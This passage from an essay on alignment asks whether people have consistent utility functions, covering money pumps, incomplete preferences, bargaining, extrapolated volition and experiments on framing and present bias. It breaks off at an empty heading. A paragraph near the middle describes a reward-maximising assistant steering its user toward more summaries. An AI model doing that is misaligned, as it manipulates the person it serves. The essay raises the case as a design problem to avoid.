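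Gaps also affect the predictive claim. Suppose an observer gives the two lives equal utility, adds 0.3 for the money, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The formula predicts that she will choose home with £1,000 over abroad 95% of the time. If she has a gap, she might choose it only about half the time. The observer could lower β to 0.1, which brings the prediction down to 51%, but the formula would also predict that she chooses home without the £1,000 over home with it nearly half the time. No value of β fits both choices. The observer could fit both by letting her weights vary between occasions, but then he would no longer be describing a single fixed function.

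Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that find incomplete preferences in real people, and they conclude that utility functions are at best approximate. They list several replacements that keep most of the mathematics. One gives each outcome a separate number for each of a person's values, and another gives it a range of numbers. A machine using either method could identify choices that the person's values don't settle.

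Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds instead that the options in such choices can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes that machines should recognise these choices and pass them to people. On her view, a person's response to a hard choice helps to shape her values. If the emigrant commits herself to staying, she may become someone for whom freedom matters more. An observer who inferred a high weight on freedom from her choice would be right about her values only after she had made it. This counts against the hidden-function claim, because there was no such weight to find when she was choosing. It also bears on the design claim, that an AI acting for a person should act on a utility function, because she loses the chance to settle what she values if the machine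 decides for her.

### What a money pump proves

The main argument that a rational person needs consistent preferences is that other people could otherwise exploit her with a money pump, a series of trades that takes her money and leaves her with what she had at the start. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and would pay up to £15 for any of these swaps. She has a ticket to Amsterdam. A trader charges her £10 to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, another £10 to swap that for one to Cardiff, and another £10 to swap that for one to Amsterdam. She has her original ticket back and is £30 poorer, and after ten rounds she has lost £300.

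Foresight sometimes protects her. Suppose she knows that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses an offer, and that if she holds the Cardiff ticket, she will swap it for Amsterdam. So when she holds Bangkok, she can see that if she accepts Cardiff, she will end up with Amsterdam and be £30 poorer. She refuses and goes to Bangkok, having paid £10 for a trip she likes better than the one she started with.

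A more persistent trader can exploit her anyway. Suppose he makes exactly three offers, each time offering to swap her ticket for one to the next city in the cycle for £10, even if she refused the previous offer. She knows she will accept the final offer whatever ticket she holds. At the second offer, holding Bangkok, she can refuse and end up with Cardiff, or accept and end up with Amsterdam for £10 more. She prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff by more than £10, so she accepts. Similar reasoning leads her to accept the first offer, because refusing it would also leave her with Cardiff. She therefore pays £30 to end up with the ticket she already had, despite foreseeing every step.

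The money-pump argument shows that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money for nothing, which is a good reason not to build a machine that acts on those preferences for her. It does not support the predictive claim, because it does not show that people's preferences are free of cycles. We also rarely see people lose their savings this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that competitive markets eliminate traders who run money pumps, which would let people with inconsistent preferences survive.

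The argument also assumes that the traveller cares only about which ticket and how much money she ends up with. In the discussion under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the commenter Habryka defends the money-pump argument by saying that if you offer him a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another back, he won't take them at any price, unless he really likes taxis. But someone who does like taxis can pay for both rides without losing anything she cares about. Steven Byrnes argues that money pumps are a problem only for someone whose preferences are exclusively about the state of the world in the distant future. Anyone else can accept that a trader could exploit her behaviour and still want to behave that way.

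Habryka replied that a person can care about how she makes decisions and still avoid exploitation. Some complicated utility function would then fit her behaviour, but neither she nor anyone else need have access to it, and it need not affect how she decides. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives little support to the hidden-function claim, because a function that plays no part in her decisions doesn't explain them.

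### Whether incomplete preferences are exploitable

A gap in someone's preferences can also cost them money. Suppose an employer offers the emigrant a job at home with a £1,000 bonus. She doesn't prefer either this job or a job abroad, so she may choose the one abroad, and does. She then gives it up for the same job at home without the bonus, which she also doesn't rank against the job abroad. Neither choice went against her preferences, but she has ended up with a job she likes less than the one she first turned down.

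The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump of this kind to argue for completeness, and then uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, his is the most extensive version of the case for the axioms. His arguments for all four therefore depend on whether the emigrant can protect herself while her preferences remain incomplete.

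She can do it by never accepting an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down, a rule Elliott Thornley suggested in 2023. Once she has rejected the job with the bonus, she can't take the job without it, so she stays abroad and loses nothing by her own standards. Sami Petersen later formalised the idea as a rule for sequences of choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The rule can't help the traveller in the same way, because she has to refuse a city she strictly prefers to the one she holds in order to stop swapping.

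But the rule can treat two people differently even when they have the same preferences and options. A second emigrant with exactly the same preferences as the first might already have the job abroad and never have heard of the bonus. If someone now offers both women the ordinary job at home, the rule lets the second take it but not the first, although they differ only in a past offer that neither can now accept. This breaks what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. The principle is attractive, since it seems odd for where you live to depend on an opportunity you have lost. The rule also requires remembering past choices, so a machine that takes over someone's affairs would need a record of what she had turned down. If the record were incomplete, the machine could still lose her the £1,000.

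After the first emigrant goes abroad, she also acts as if she preferred living abroad to the ordinary job at home, though she has no such preference. The longer she follows the rule, the more her past choices will make her act as if she had preferences she lacks. A defender of utility functions might say that she is slowly acquiring one. But that function would depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so nobody could have found it in her beforehand.

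Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's and Petersen's work strongly challenges separability, and that rationality does not require completeness. The second claim goes further than Thornley, who asked whether advanced AI systems would satisfy the axioms and took no position on whether rationality requires anyone to. They note that many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. The emigrant meets this requirement, because any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would complete her preferences consistently. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* adds that separability also conflicts with updatelessness, the idea that an agent should follow the plan it would have been best to adopt in advance, even if breaking it now looks better. Anyone who thinks that people should sometimes keep to such plans already has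 a reason to doubt separability.

The case for completeness depends on a principle that serious people reject. The case against strict cycles is much stronger, but avoiding cycles is not enough to give someone a utility function, because her preferences may still be incomplete.

### The case for assuming a utility function anyway

Vanessa Kosoy thinks arguments over the axioms miss the point. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she treats theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as evidence that expected utility is a useful model, and thinks no one should expect a watertight proof that it is philosophically correct. A few natural assumptions lead to one fairly narrow mathematical object, which control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning all use productively. In her view, researchers should start with plausible assumptions, build a theory, and judge it by whether it is rich,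 useful and explanatory. She thinks critics should offer a demonstrably better alternative or name a very concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

She is unconvinced by the objection that people have no utility function. She suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour doesn't replicate, but her main reply doesn't depend on that. She argues that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and change it when they learn about it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. This suggests to her that the irrationality is more likely to come from limited information or computing power, errors a more capable agent wouldn't make, or noise than to be a basic fact about what people want.

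This reply works well for the traveller, who will probably give up one of her three preferences if we show her how she lost £30. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also agree with part of it. They recommend modelling people as resource-rational, which means that people make good use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, may be a sensible way to avoid lengthy planning. Resource-rational models usually still contain a utility function, but subtract a penalty for the time and effort spent thinking.

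The reply works less well for the emigrant. She may see nothing to correct even after we show her the table of weights and explain the completeness axiom. Kosoy could say that she hasn't finished thinking, and that with enough time she would find out which life she prefers. Chang would say that she has no preference to find yet, and that she has to commit herself to one life. Much of the disagreement about gaps is over whether such a preference already exists. This is hard to test, because someone who makes up her mind after a year of thought might have either discovered a preference or formed one.

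The advice to begin with the simple model is reasonable even if the model is false. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* suspects that a utility function describing everything a person does would be at least about as complex as their genome, and would still fail where their preferences are exploitable or missing. Nobody could work with a function that complex. Physicists ignore air resistance when they first calculate a ball's path, and add it if the answer is wrong. Kosoy allows for similar corrections and mentions quantilization, in which a machine picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options rather than always taking the one with the highest expected utility.

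A defender can also argue that alignment already presupposes that people have values. When critics say that a machine has manipulated someone or served her badly, they assume that some results are better for her than others. The defender can add that a machine managing the emigrant's lease must either renew or cancel it, even if it refuses to rank the two options. Both points seem right, and they support the design claim more than they support the other two claims. But the standard for what is better for her could have gaps, and where it does, the machine can often ask her before the lease runs out.

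### Several selves as one agent

A defender of the model can account for people who feel torn by treating each side of the conflict as an agent with its own utility function, and then combining them. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. By the same reasoning, a person made up of several selves could still have one utility function. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and neither do each self's choices between lotteries, because the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary.

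Fairness is another problem. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, gives an example of a couple who want to treat each other fairly across different ways things could have gone. We can illustrate this by supposing that such a couple must travel together, and that he values Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, while she values them the other way round.

| Plan | His expected utility | Her expected utility | Sum | Product |
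|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum makes the couple indifferent between all three plans. Most couples in this position would rather toss a coin. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two expected utilities, also selects the coin toss. But it violates the independence axiom, which implies that a couple indifferent between Cardiff and Amsterdam should also be indifferent between either city and a toss between them. We could restore the axiom by counting "Cardiff after a fair toss" and "Cardiff because he insisted" as different outcomes, but then outcomes would have to include how the decision was made.

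Kosoy accepts Nash bargaining as a useful departure from the standard model, and says that it can still be recast in von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, as a game against an imaginary opponent. The following identity helps to show how. For two utilities u and v that are not negative,

√(uv) = the lower limit, over all a > 0, of (a · u + v/a) / 2

Maximising the product is therefore the same as maximising a weighted sum while an opponent picks the worst weights. For Cardiff, his pleasure counts for almost nothing when the opponent sets a close to 0, and the total falls towards 0. For the coin toss, the opponent can't push the total below 0.5. Kosoy says the mathematics of expected utility remains useful. Still, the couple have no single utility function over destinations, and neither would a person with two such selves.

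### Whether reflection would make values coherent

The utility function that matters may be one a person doesn't have yet. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, reproduce his definition, which begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The definition also refers to growing up further together, and it counts only the parts of the extrapolation that converge and the wishes that cohere. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states a version for individuals, in which a person's values would converge to some utility function if she had enough time and resources for reflection. Someone could accept this without accepting that she has a utility function now, or the reverse.

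The argument for convergence is that reflection removes mistakes. Someone who discovers that her preferences are circular has a reason to change them, and if every violation of the axioms is a mistake of this kind, enough reflection should remove them all. Much of what the critics say about people as they are would then not refute the design claim. The addict who wishes to be free of his craving, for instance, is already judging which of his desires should count.

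But the demand for coherence doesn't determine which ranking she ends up with. The traveller can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences and keeping the other two, and each reversal gives her a consistent ranking with a different favourite. Reversing her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff puts Cardiff first, reversing Cardiff over Bangkok puts Bangkok first, and reversing Bangkok over Amsterdam puts Amsterdam first. Her choice might depend on which argument she hears first, or how tired she is. An AI that extrapolated her wishes would need some further reason to prefer one path of reflection to another.

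Reflection might also leave gaps in people's preferences, and the money pump arguments don't show that this would be a mistake. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* suggests that people who learn about expected utility sometimes imitate it, and become better at it because they believe in it. If so, the fact that people become more consistent as they study decision theory wouldn't show that every mind would do so by thinking harder, because a different ideal might have shaped these people just as well.

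Chang's objection applies even if reflection does converge. She imagines Adam, an unapologetic narcissist who always puts himself first. Even if we corrected his logic and his factual mistakes, made his attitudes consistent and gave him a fuller imagination, he might still be a narcissist. His preferences would then be coherent but would not reflect human values. Chang concludes that the values themselves have to be the standard for alignment. Defenders of extrapolation could reply that Yudkowsky's definition includes becoming more the people we wished we were, but Adam may not wish to be anyone else. That is a problem for extrapolation if we want the machine to be good rather than to serve Adam.

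### Constructing a utility function

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour can't reveal a person's reward function, responded by trying to build one. His 2019 research agenda starts from partial preferences. These are comparisons a person makes in her mental models, usually between two imagined situations that differ in a few respects while everything else stays vague. The AI would identify many of these comparisons, extend them to situations she hasn't imagined, put them on a common scale, and combine them into one utility function. It would also use her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences and about how to combine them.

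Invented numbers can illustrate the emigrant's choice. When she imagines being able to vote, she prefers it to not being able to, with a strength of 4. When she imagines not worrying about rent, she prefers that to worrying, with a strength of 5. If the AI simply adds up these preferences, moving abroad ranks higher. But suppose she also believes that money worries shouldn't decide political questions, so the AI halves the weight on rent. That preference then counts for 2.5, and staying at home ranks higher. Either way, the ranking covers two whole lives that she has never compared as wholes herself.

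Armstrong takes people's preferences to be contradictory, changeable and incomplete, and asks how a machine could reasonably construct a utility function from them, so his programme does not rely on the hidden-function claim. He accepts that the procedure involves many free choices, which would lead to different functions, and aims for a result that is good enough rather than uniquely right. The AI would use a theory of what happens inside the person as well as her behaviour, which helps with the proofs. But it would need a way to find mental models in a brain and decide what they represent, which is the problem of the unlabelled parts again. Some of the models may not exist until someone asks a question. A person who has never thought about whether she wants tea or coffee may imagine a small tea and a large coffee, or the reverse, depending on how we phrase the question.

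Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to filling the gaps in people's preferences at all. If a machine decides which career is best for someone who has no preference between careers, it may steer her towards that career before she has made up her mind. They would rather build machines that leave such gaps open, and they apply the same idea to the machine's own preferences. An assistant might get a reward of 10 for summarising an article and 4 for helping with a tax return. If it maximises its total reward over a month, it gains by persuading its user to ask for more summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it complete preferences only between courses of events in which the same requests come at the same times. It would try to do each task well, but would have no preference between a month of summaries and a month of tax returns, and so no reason to steer the user towards either. They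 admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into a system at scale, and that an AI with a single utility function might also be safe if it remained uncertain what that function was.

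## Laboratory experiments on inconsistent choices

A utility function gives an outcome the same number however we describe it and whenever we ask about it. Experimenters can test whether people's choices are this consistent by keeping the outcomes fixed and changing the wording, the type of question or the date of asking.

### Two descriptions of one outcome

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the programme with the certain outcome. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody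 would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the programme with the certain outcome.

No student answered both versions, so the experiment did not show any individual reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other.

The effect is easy to reproduce, although its size varies. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared five online platforms using Cramér's V, which is 0 when the wording makes no difference and 1 when it determines every answer. The values ranged from 0.21 to 0.51, compared with about 0.50 for Tversky and Kahneman's percentages.

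Critics of the disease problem point out that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The two versions would then describe different outcomes, so it would be reasonable to answer them differently. Earlier experiments that described both programmes in full typically found no framing effect, but they usually had fewer than 100 participants.

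DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, they took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. When both options spelled out the good and the bad results, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The effect shrank from about 24 percentage points to 10, so incomplete descriptions may account for more than half of the standard effect in this sample. With either wording, most choices favoured the certain option for both gains and losses, so describing the results as losses weakened the average preference for certainty but did not reverse it.

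Other wordings had much larger effects. In the terms of the disease problem, people took the gamble 11% of the time when they compared "200 people are saved" with "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved". They took it 82% of the time when they compared "400 people die" with "a 1/3 chance that no people die". Both pairs describe the same programmes if we fill in the outcomes they omit. A machine that learned from answers like these would infer opposite attitudes to risk, depending on the wording of the questions.

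Tversky and Kahneman also found that most people chose a combination of options that was worse in every respect than another available to them. They gave 150 students two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of the students. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers added up the amounts for another group of 86 students, all 86 chose the better pair. This supports Kosoy's view that people abandon irrational choices once they see what is wrong with them, at least where the mistake is this easy to see.

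### Prospect theory

A further experiment tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Of 77 people, 78% preferred a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Of 81 others, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, someone who maximises expected utility takes the $30 in the first problem when

u(30) > 0.8 · u(45)

and in the second when 0.25 · u(30) > 0.2 · u(45), which is the same condition divided by four. So her answers to the two problems should match.

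Someone might defend the switch by rejecting independence, perhaps because she would blame herself for gambling away a certain $30. That defence is harder to apply to a third group, who played a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45 if it continued. Their overall chances were the same as in the second problem, yet 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten in each group played for real money.

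Kahneman and Tversky had proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain such results. It replaces expected utility with

value = π(p) · v(x) + π(q) · v(y)

where x and y are gains or losses relative to some reference point, such as what the person has now, and p and q are their probabilities. The function v flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The weight π(p) exaggerates small probabilities and understates moderate and large ones.

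To see how v produces the disease result, suppose it is the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for deaths, and leave the probabilities unweighted. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so the certain programme is better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people is worth −20 and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or −16.3, so the gamble is better. The weights explain the $30 problems. Suppose $30 is worth 0.7 and $45 is worth 1, and that π is 1 for certainty, 0.6 for 80%, 0.29 for 25% and 0.26 for 20%. The certain $30 is then worth more than the 80% chance of $45 (0.7 against 0.6), but the 25% chance of $30 is worth less than the 20% chance of $45 (0.20 against 0.26).

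The 1979 experiments had between 64 and 141 participants per question. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), by Kai Ruggeri and collaborators, repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. It reports that 94% of the questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though most effects were smaller than the originals. Evidence was weakest for the claim that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. In the comparison that failed, participants were about evenly split on both questions.

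Everyone in this replication answered every question, so the researchers could check whether each person's pairs of answers fitted a theory. Prospect theory fitted 91% of the pairs and expected utility about 44%, partly because prospect theory is more permissive. A pair like the two $30 problems has four possible patterns of answers. Expected utility allows two of them and prospect theory three, so random answers would fit the theories 50% and 75% of the time. Participants' answers fitted prospect theory better than random answers would have, and fitted expected utility slightly worse. But Kahneman and Tversky designed these questions to expose failures of expected utility, so the 44% is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary life.

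Someone who follows prospect theory is predictable, but the theory's value function v is not a utility function over outcomes, because the same outcome can be a gain from one reference point and a loss from another. An alignment researcher could treat the theory as a description of a person's planner and look for a fixed reward function behind it. The researcher would then have to decide whether the person's strong dislike of losses is part of what they want or a mistake about how to get it. Tversky and Kahneman saw this difficulty with insurance. People pay much more to eliminate a risk than to halve it, but they may be buying relief from worry as well as protection, so it is hard to tell whether they overvalue eliminating the risk or undervalue reducing it.

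### Choosing a gamble and naming its price

The way people are asked can also reverse their preference. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of finding out which gamble a person prefers. For example, one bet might give a 90% chance of £10 and another a 10% chance of £90, so both pay £9 on average. Many people take the safer bet when asked to choose, but many of them set a higher minimum price for selling the long shot, say £12 against £8.

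These answers are inconsistent. Her prices imply that she values the long shot (£12) more than the safer bet (£8), but she chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect, but it persisted when they used real payments and tighter controls.

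People can reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing without having a cycle like the traveller's. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot, and only a small share to cyclic preferences. A person's choices and prices could then each be consistent but rank the bets differently, and an observer who collected only one kind of answer would see no inconsistency. The common method of training language models relies on annotators choosing between two responses. Consistent choices don't show that the same annotators would rank the responses the same way if they rated each one separately.

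### How close people come to consistency

We can't use experiments built to expose inconsistency to estimate how common it is. In a 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman instead gave a large sample of Dutch adults a series of budgets to divide between two accounts. A coin toss decided which account would pay, and the price of putting money in each varied. The researchers scored how close each person's decisions came to maximising some utility function.

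To see how the score works, suppose a participant has 100 points to spend on red and blue tickets. A coin toss will decide which colour wins, and each winning ticket pays £1.

| Round | Price of a red ticket | Price of a blue ticket | She buys | The other round's purchase would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 point | 40 red, 20 blue | 80 points |
| B | 1 point | 2 points | 20 red, 40 blue | 80 points |

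In round A, she could have bought 20 red and 40 blue tickets with 20 points to spare, so her choice implies that she prefers 40 red and 20 blue. Her choice in round B implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with each extra ticket can fit both choices. To score her, we imagine shrinking her budgets until the contradiction disappears. The other purchase would have used up a budget of 80 points, so at that level the two choices are compatible and her score is 0.8. Since the coin is fair, both purchases give her an even chance of £40 or £20, so she twice spent 100 points on a gamble she could have had for 80.

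A score of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function then fits all of them. Most of Choi and colleagues' participants scored below 1, but the average was high, and much higher than random choices would produce. Scores tended to be higher among people who were younger, richer or better educated. People with higher scores also had more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and education. The link with wealth suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer.

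This is the best laboratory evidence for the predictive claim that people behave as if they maximised utility. But it covers only one kind of question, asked many times in the same format, so it does not test whether people would choose differently if the experimenter described the accounts as losses or asked for prices. A high score also doesn't show that a utility function explains the behaviour. Someone who puts everything in the cheaper account because that is the quickest way to finish also scores 1.

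### Choices that change when the day comes

Time inconsistency is harder to test because the experimenter has to ask about the same options twice. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had participants choose a snack to receive a week later, then unexpectedly let them choose again when the day came. Strack and Taubinsky report in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021) that about 50% chose a healthy snack in advance and about 20% did so on the day. Switches to the unhealthy snack were far more common than switches the other way.

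In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger published a similar experiment on work. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Any of their decisions could be the one that counted, so they had a reason to answer truthfully each time. They assigned roughly half of the work to the earlier date when choosing in advance, but about 45% when choosing on the day itself. Present bias, which gives extra weight to whatever happens now, would explain this change.

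Augenblick and colleagues found fewer reversals when people divided money between dates than when they divided work. One explanation is that people can receive £20 today and spend it later, but they have to do today's work today. If so, choices about when to receive money reveal little about how people weigh present against future experience.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical questions about money, with amounts adjusted for local incomes. Americans, for instance, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The researchers looked for five patterns that the standard model of discounting does not predict. In one, people preferred $500 now to $550 in a year, but preferred $550 in two years to $500 in one. In another, people's choices changed only because the same options were described differently.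 Some people would take $500 now rather than wait a year for an extra $50, but would also wait a year for $550 rather than pay $50 to have it now.

Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one of the five patterns, and 33% showed more than one. The most common pattern, found in 40% of participants, was discounting gains more heavily than losses. The patterns appeared in every country, and differences between people in the same country were much larger than differences between countries.

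Ruggeri and colleagues call the first of these patterns present bias, but they asked all the questions on the same day, so their data don't show that anyone would abandon a plan. Someone whose boiler has just broken may take $500 now and still be happy to wait the extra year when the money is further off, and she could keep to that plan when next year comes. The 46% who showed none of the five patterns were not necessarily good planners, because people who always took the earlier money counted as consistent. The study also found that most of the patterns were less common where inflation was higher. In those countries, taking the money at once is often sensible.

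### What a consistent person could have learned

The experiments with snacks and work did ask people twice, but the two decisions were a week apart. Strack and Taubinsky show that a person with a fixed utility function could produce nearly all the published results if she learned something between the decisions or her needs varied from day to day.

They explain the snack experiment as follows. On 80% of days, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20%, she has overeaten and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. If she doesn't know in advance which kind of day it will be, the unhealthy snack has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she orders the healthy one. Suppose 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62% do. In advance, all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62% choose the healthy snack, about 50% in total. On the day, only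 the 20% who have overeaten still want it. About 30% of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way, yet they all maximised the same utility function throughout.

The same thing can happen with work. Suppose the cost of doing a share x of the work is x² on the first day and c(1 − x)² on the second, where c is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. The average value of c is 1, so someone deciding in advance splits the work evenly. On the first day, she learns what c will be. If it is 0.5, she does a third of the work that day, and if it is 3, she does three-quarters. On average she does about 42% on the first day, although she planned to do 50% and has no present bias.

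Strack and Taubinsky then asked how much present bias the 2015 experiment implies, given an even split in advance and an average of 45% on the day. They measured it as the weight a worker gives to later effort compared with immediate effort, where 1 means no present bias and lower numbers mean more. Each row of this table fits the same data exactly.

| What the worker learns between the two decisions | Weight if cost rises with the square of effort | Weight if it rises with the cube |
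|---|---|---|
| How hard both days will be, with no link between them | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard the second day will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first day will be, with no link to the second | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The same, but a hard first day predicts a somewhat harder second day | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| The same, but a hard first day predicts an even harder second day | 1.53 | 8.17 |

Economists have usually made the assumption in the top line. The one in the bottom line implies that people care far more about later costs than immediate ones. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one assumption to another, so we can't use it to measure how present-biased the participants were.

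Strack and Taubinsky also proved a general result for options that lie along a line, like shares of work, where the person likes options less the further they are from her favourite. If we know her full ranking in advance, her later choices rule out a consistent utility function only if there are two options whose order she reverses every time. For example, suppose 99 out of 100 people who ordered the healthy snack later prefer the unhealthy one. All 100 could still have been right to order it, if each had a 1 in 100 chance of craving healthy food and that craving would be more than 99 times as strong as the preference for the unhealthy snack. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that rules out a consistent utility function.

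As with the proofs about planners and rewards, an explanation can be possible but implausible. The snack explanation works only if the craving on days of overeating is more than four times as strong as the usual preference, and evidence about appetites could show that this is false. Strack and Taubinsky agree that the experiments have some value. In most studies, choices change towards whatever is more immediately pleasant, which they think is unlikely to be a coincidence.

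However, there is evidence that people's needs vary. Read and van Leeuwen found that hunger had a large effect on what people chose. If a stable bias caused the changes, the same people should change their minds each time. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger tested people's food choices twice and found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.33 between the two tests, so stable differences between people explained at most 11% of the variation. In Augenblick and colleagues' data, the figure was at most 2%. These low figures make it risky to label someone as impatient because she changed her mind once. They don't prove that people had good reasons for changing their plans, because careless answers would also lower the correlation.

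Asking people whether they would pay to be held to their plans helps a little in measuring present bias. In the 2015 experiment, participants who wanted such a commitment also tended to have lower estimated weights. But a consistent person who expects her needs to vary has a reason to refuse a commitment, and a present-biased person who values flexibility may have one too. Adding these answers therefore does not determine how present-biased people are.

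### Designs that escape the objection

We can separate present bias from learning if we measure both decisions against something whose value stays the same. Strack and Taubinsky suggest changing the snack experiment so that people state, both in advance and on the day, how much of a later payment they would give up to get the snack they prefer. The payment would arrive on the same date in both cases. Suppose a person would give up $1 in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one. If she were consistent and understood her own chances, this average would be $1. Hunger can change what she would pay on a particular day, but it can't explain why the average differs from what she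 offered in advance.

Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this method in 2019, asking people how much work they would do for various amounts of money, paid later. If a worker gives later costs and benefits 80% of the weight of immediate ones, she will want 25% more money for an extra task on the day than she did in advance, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. Strack and Taubinsky think that this study and similar ones can measure present bias. An experimenter could also avoid using money by letting people move work between next week and a date a year away, since few people learn anything during the coming week about how hard they will find work a year from now.

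The method still assumes that the value of the later money doesn't depend on how tired or hungry the person is, and that nothing she learns in between changes how much she needs it. That is plausible for small payments a week apart, but much less so for a decision about a pension, where a person may lose her job between the two occasions. The method also assumes that people predict their own future needs correctly on average. Someone who always underestimates her future tiredness will also raise her price on the day, even though she has no present bias. The design would show that she doesn't fit the consistent model, but it couldn't identify the reason.

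### Which choice expresses what a person wants

Even a perfect experiment would leave a machine with two conflicting choices and no rule for which to follow. Sometimes the answer is easy, as with the students who lost $10 by treating their two decisions separately and would surely want an assistant to consider them together. But in the disease problem, a person can see that both versions describe the same programmes and still not know which programme she prefers. Counting lives saved is no more accurate than counting deaths. We could ask her to think it over, but treating her considered answer as the true one is a normative assumption that does not come from the experiment.

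The snack choices are a harder case. Suppose an assistant orders a woman's food a week ahead, and she often asks for crisps after ordering fruit. If she is present-biased and would rather keep to her plan, the assistant might help by not stocking crisps. If her appetite varies and she can't predict it, the assistant should let her decide on the day. Her requests fit both explanations. Measuring how much of a later payment she would give up for each choice could show which is closer to the truth. But even if she is present-biased, that wouldn't settle whether her plan should count for more than her wish for crisps, since she made both choices and will have to live with either.

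## Surveys that follow people's values over years

The experiments with snacks and work lasted about a week, while the lawyer who gave up a partnership to teach took fifteen years to change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that alignment research should treat changing preferences as normal. It divides preferences into passing wants, practical goals, personal commitments and abstract values, and argues that all of these layers change, though it describes abstract values as relatively persistent. Researchers need panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions over many years, to find out how persistent those values are.

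### How far basic values move

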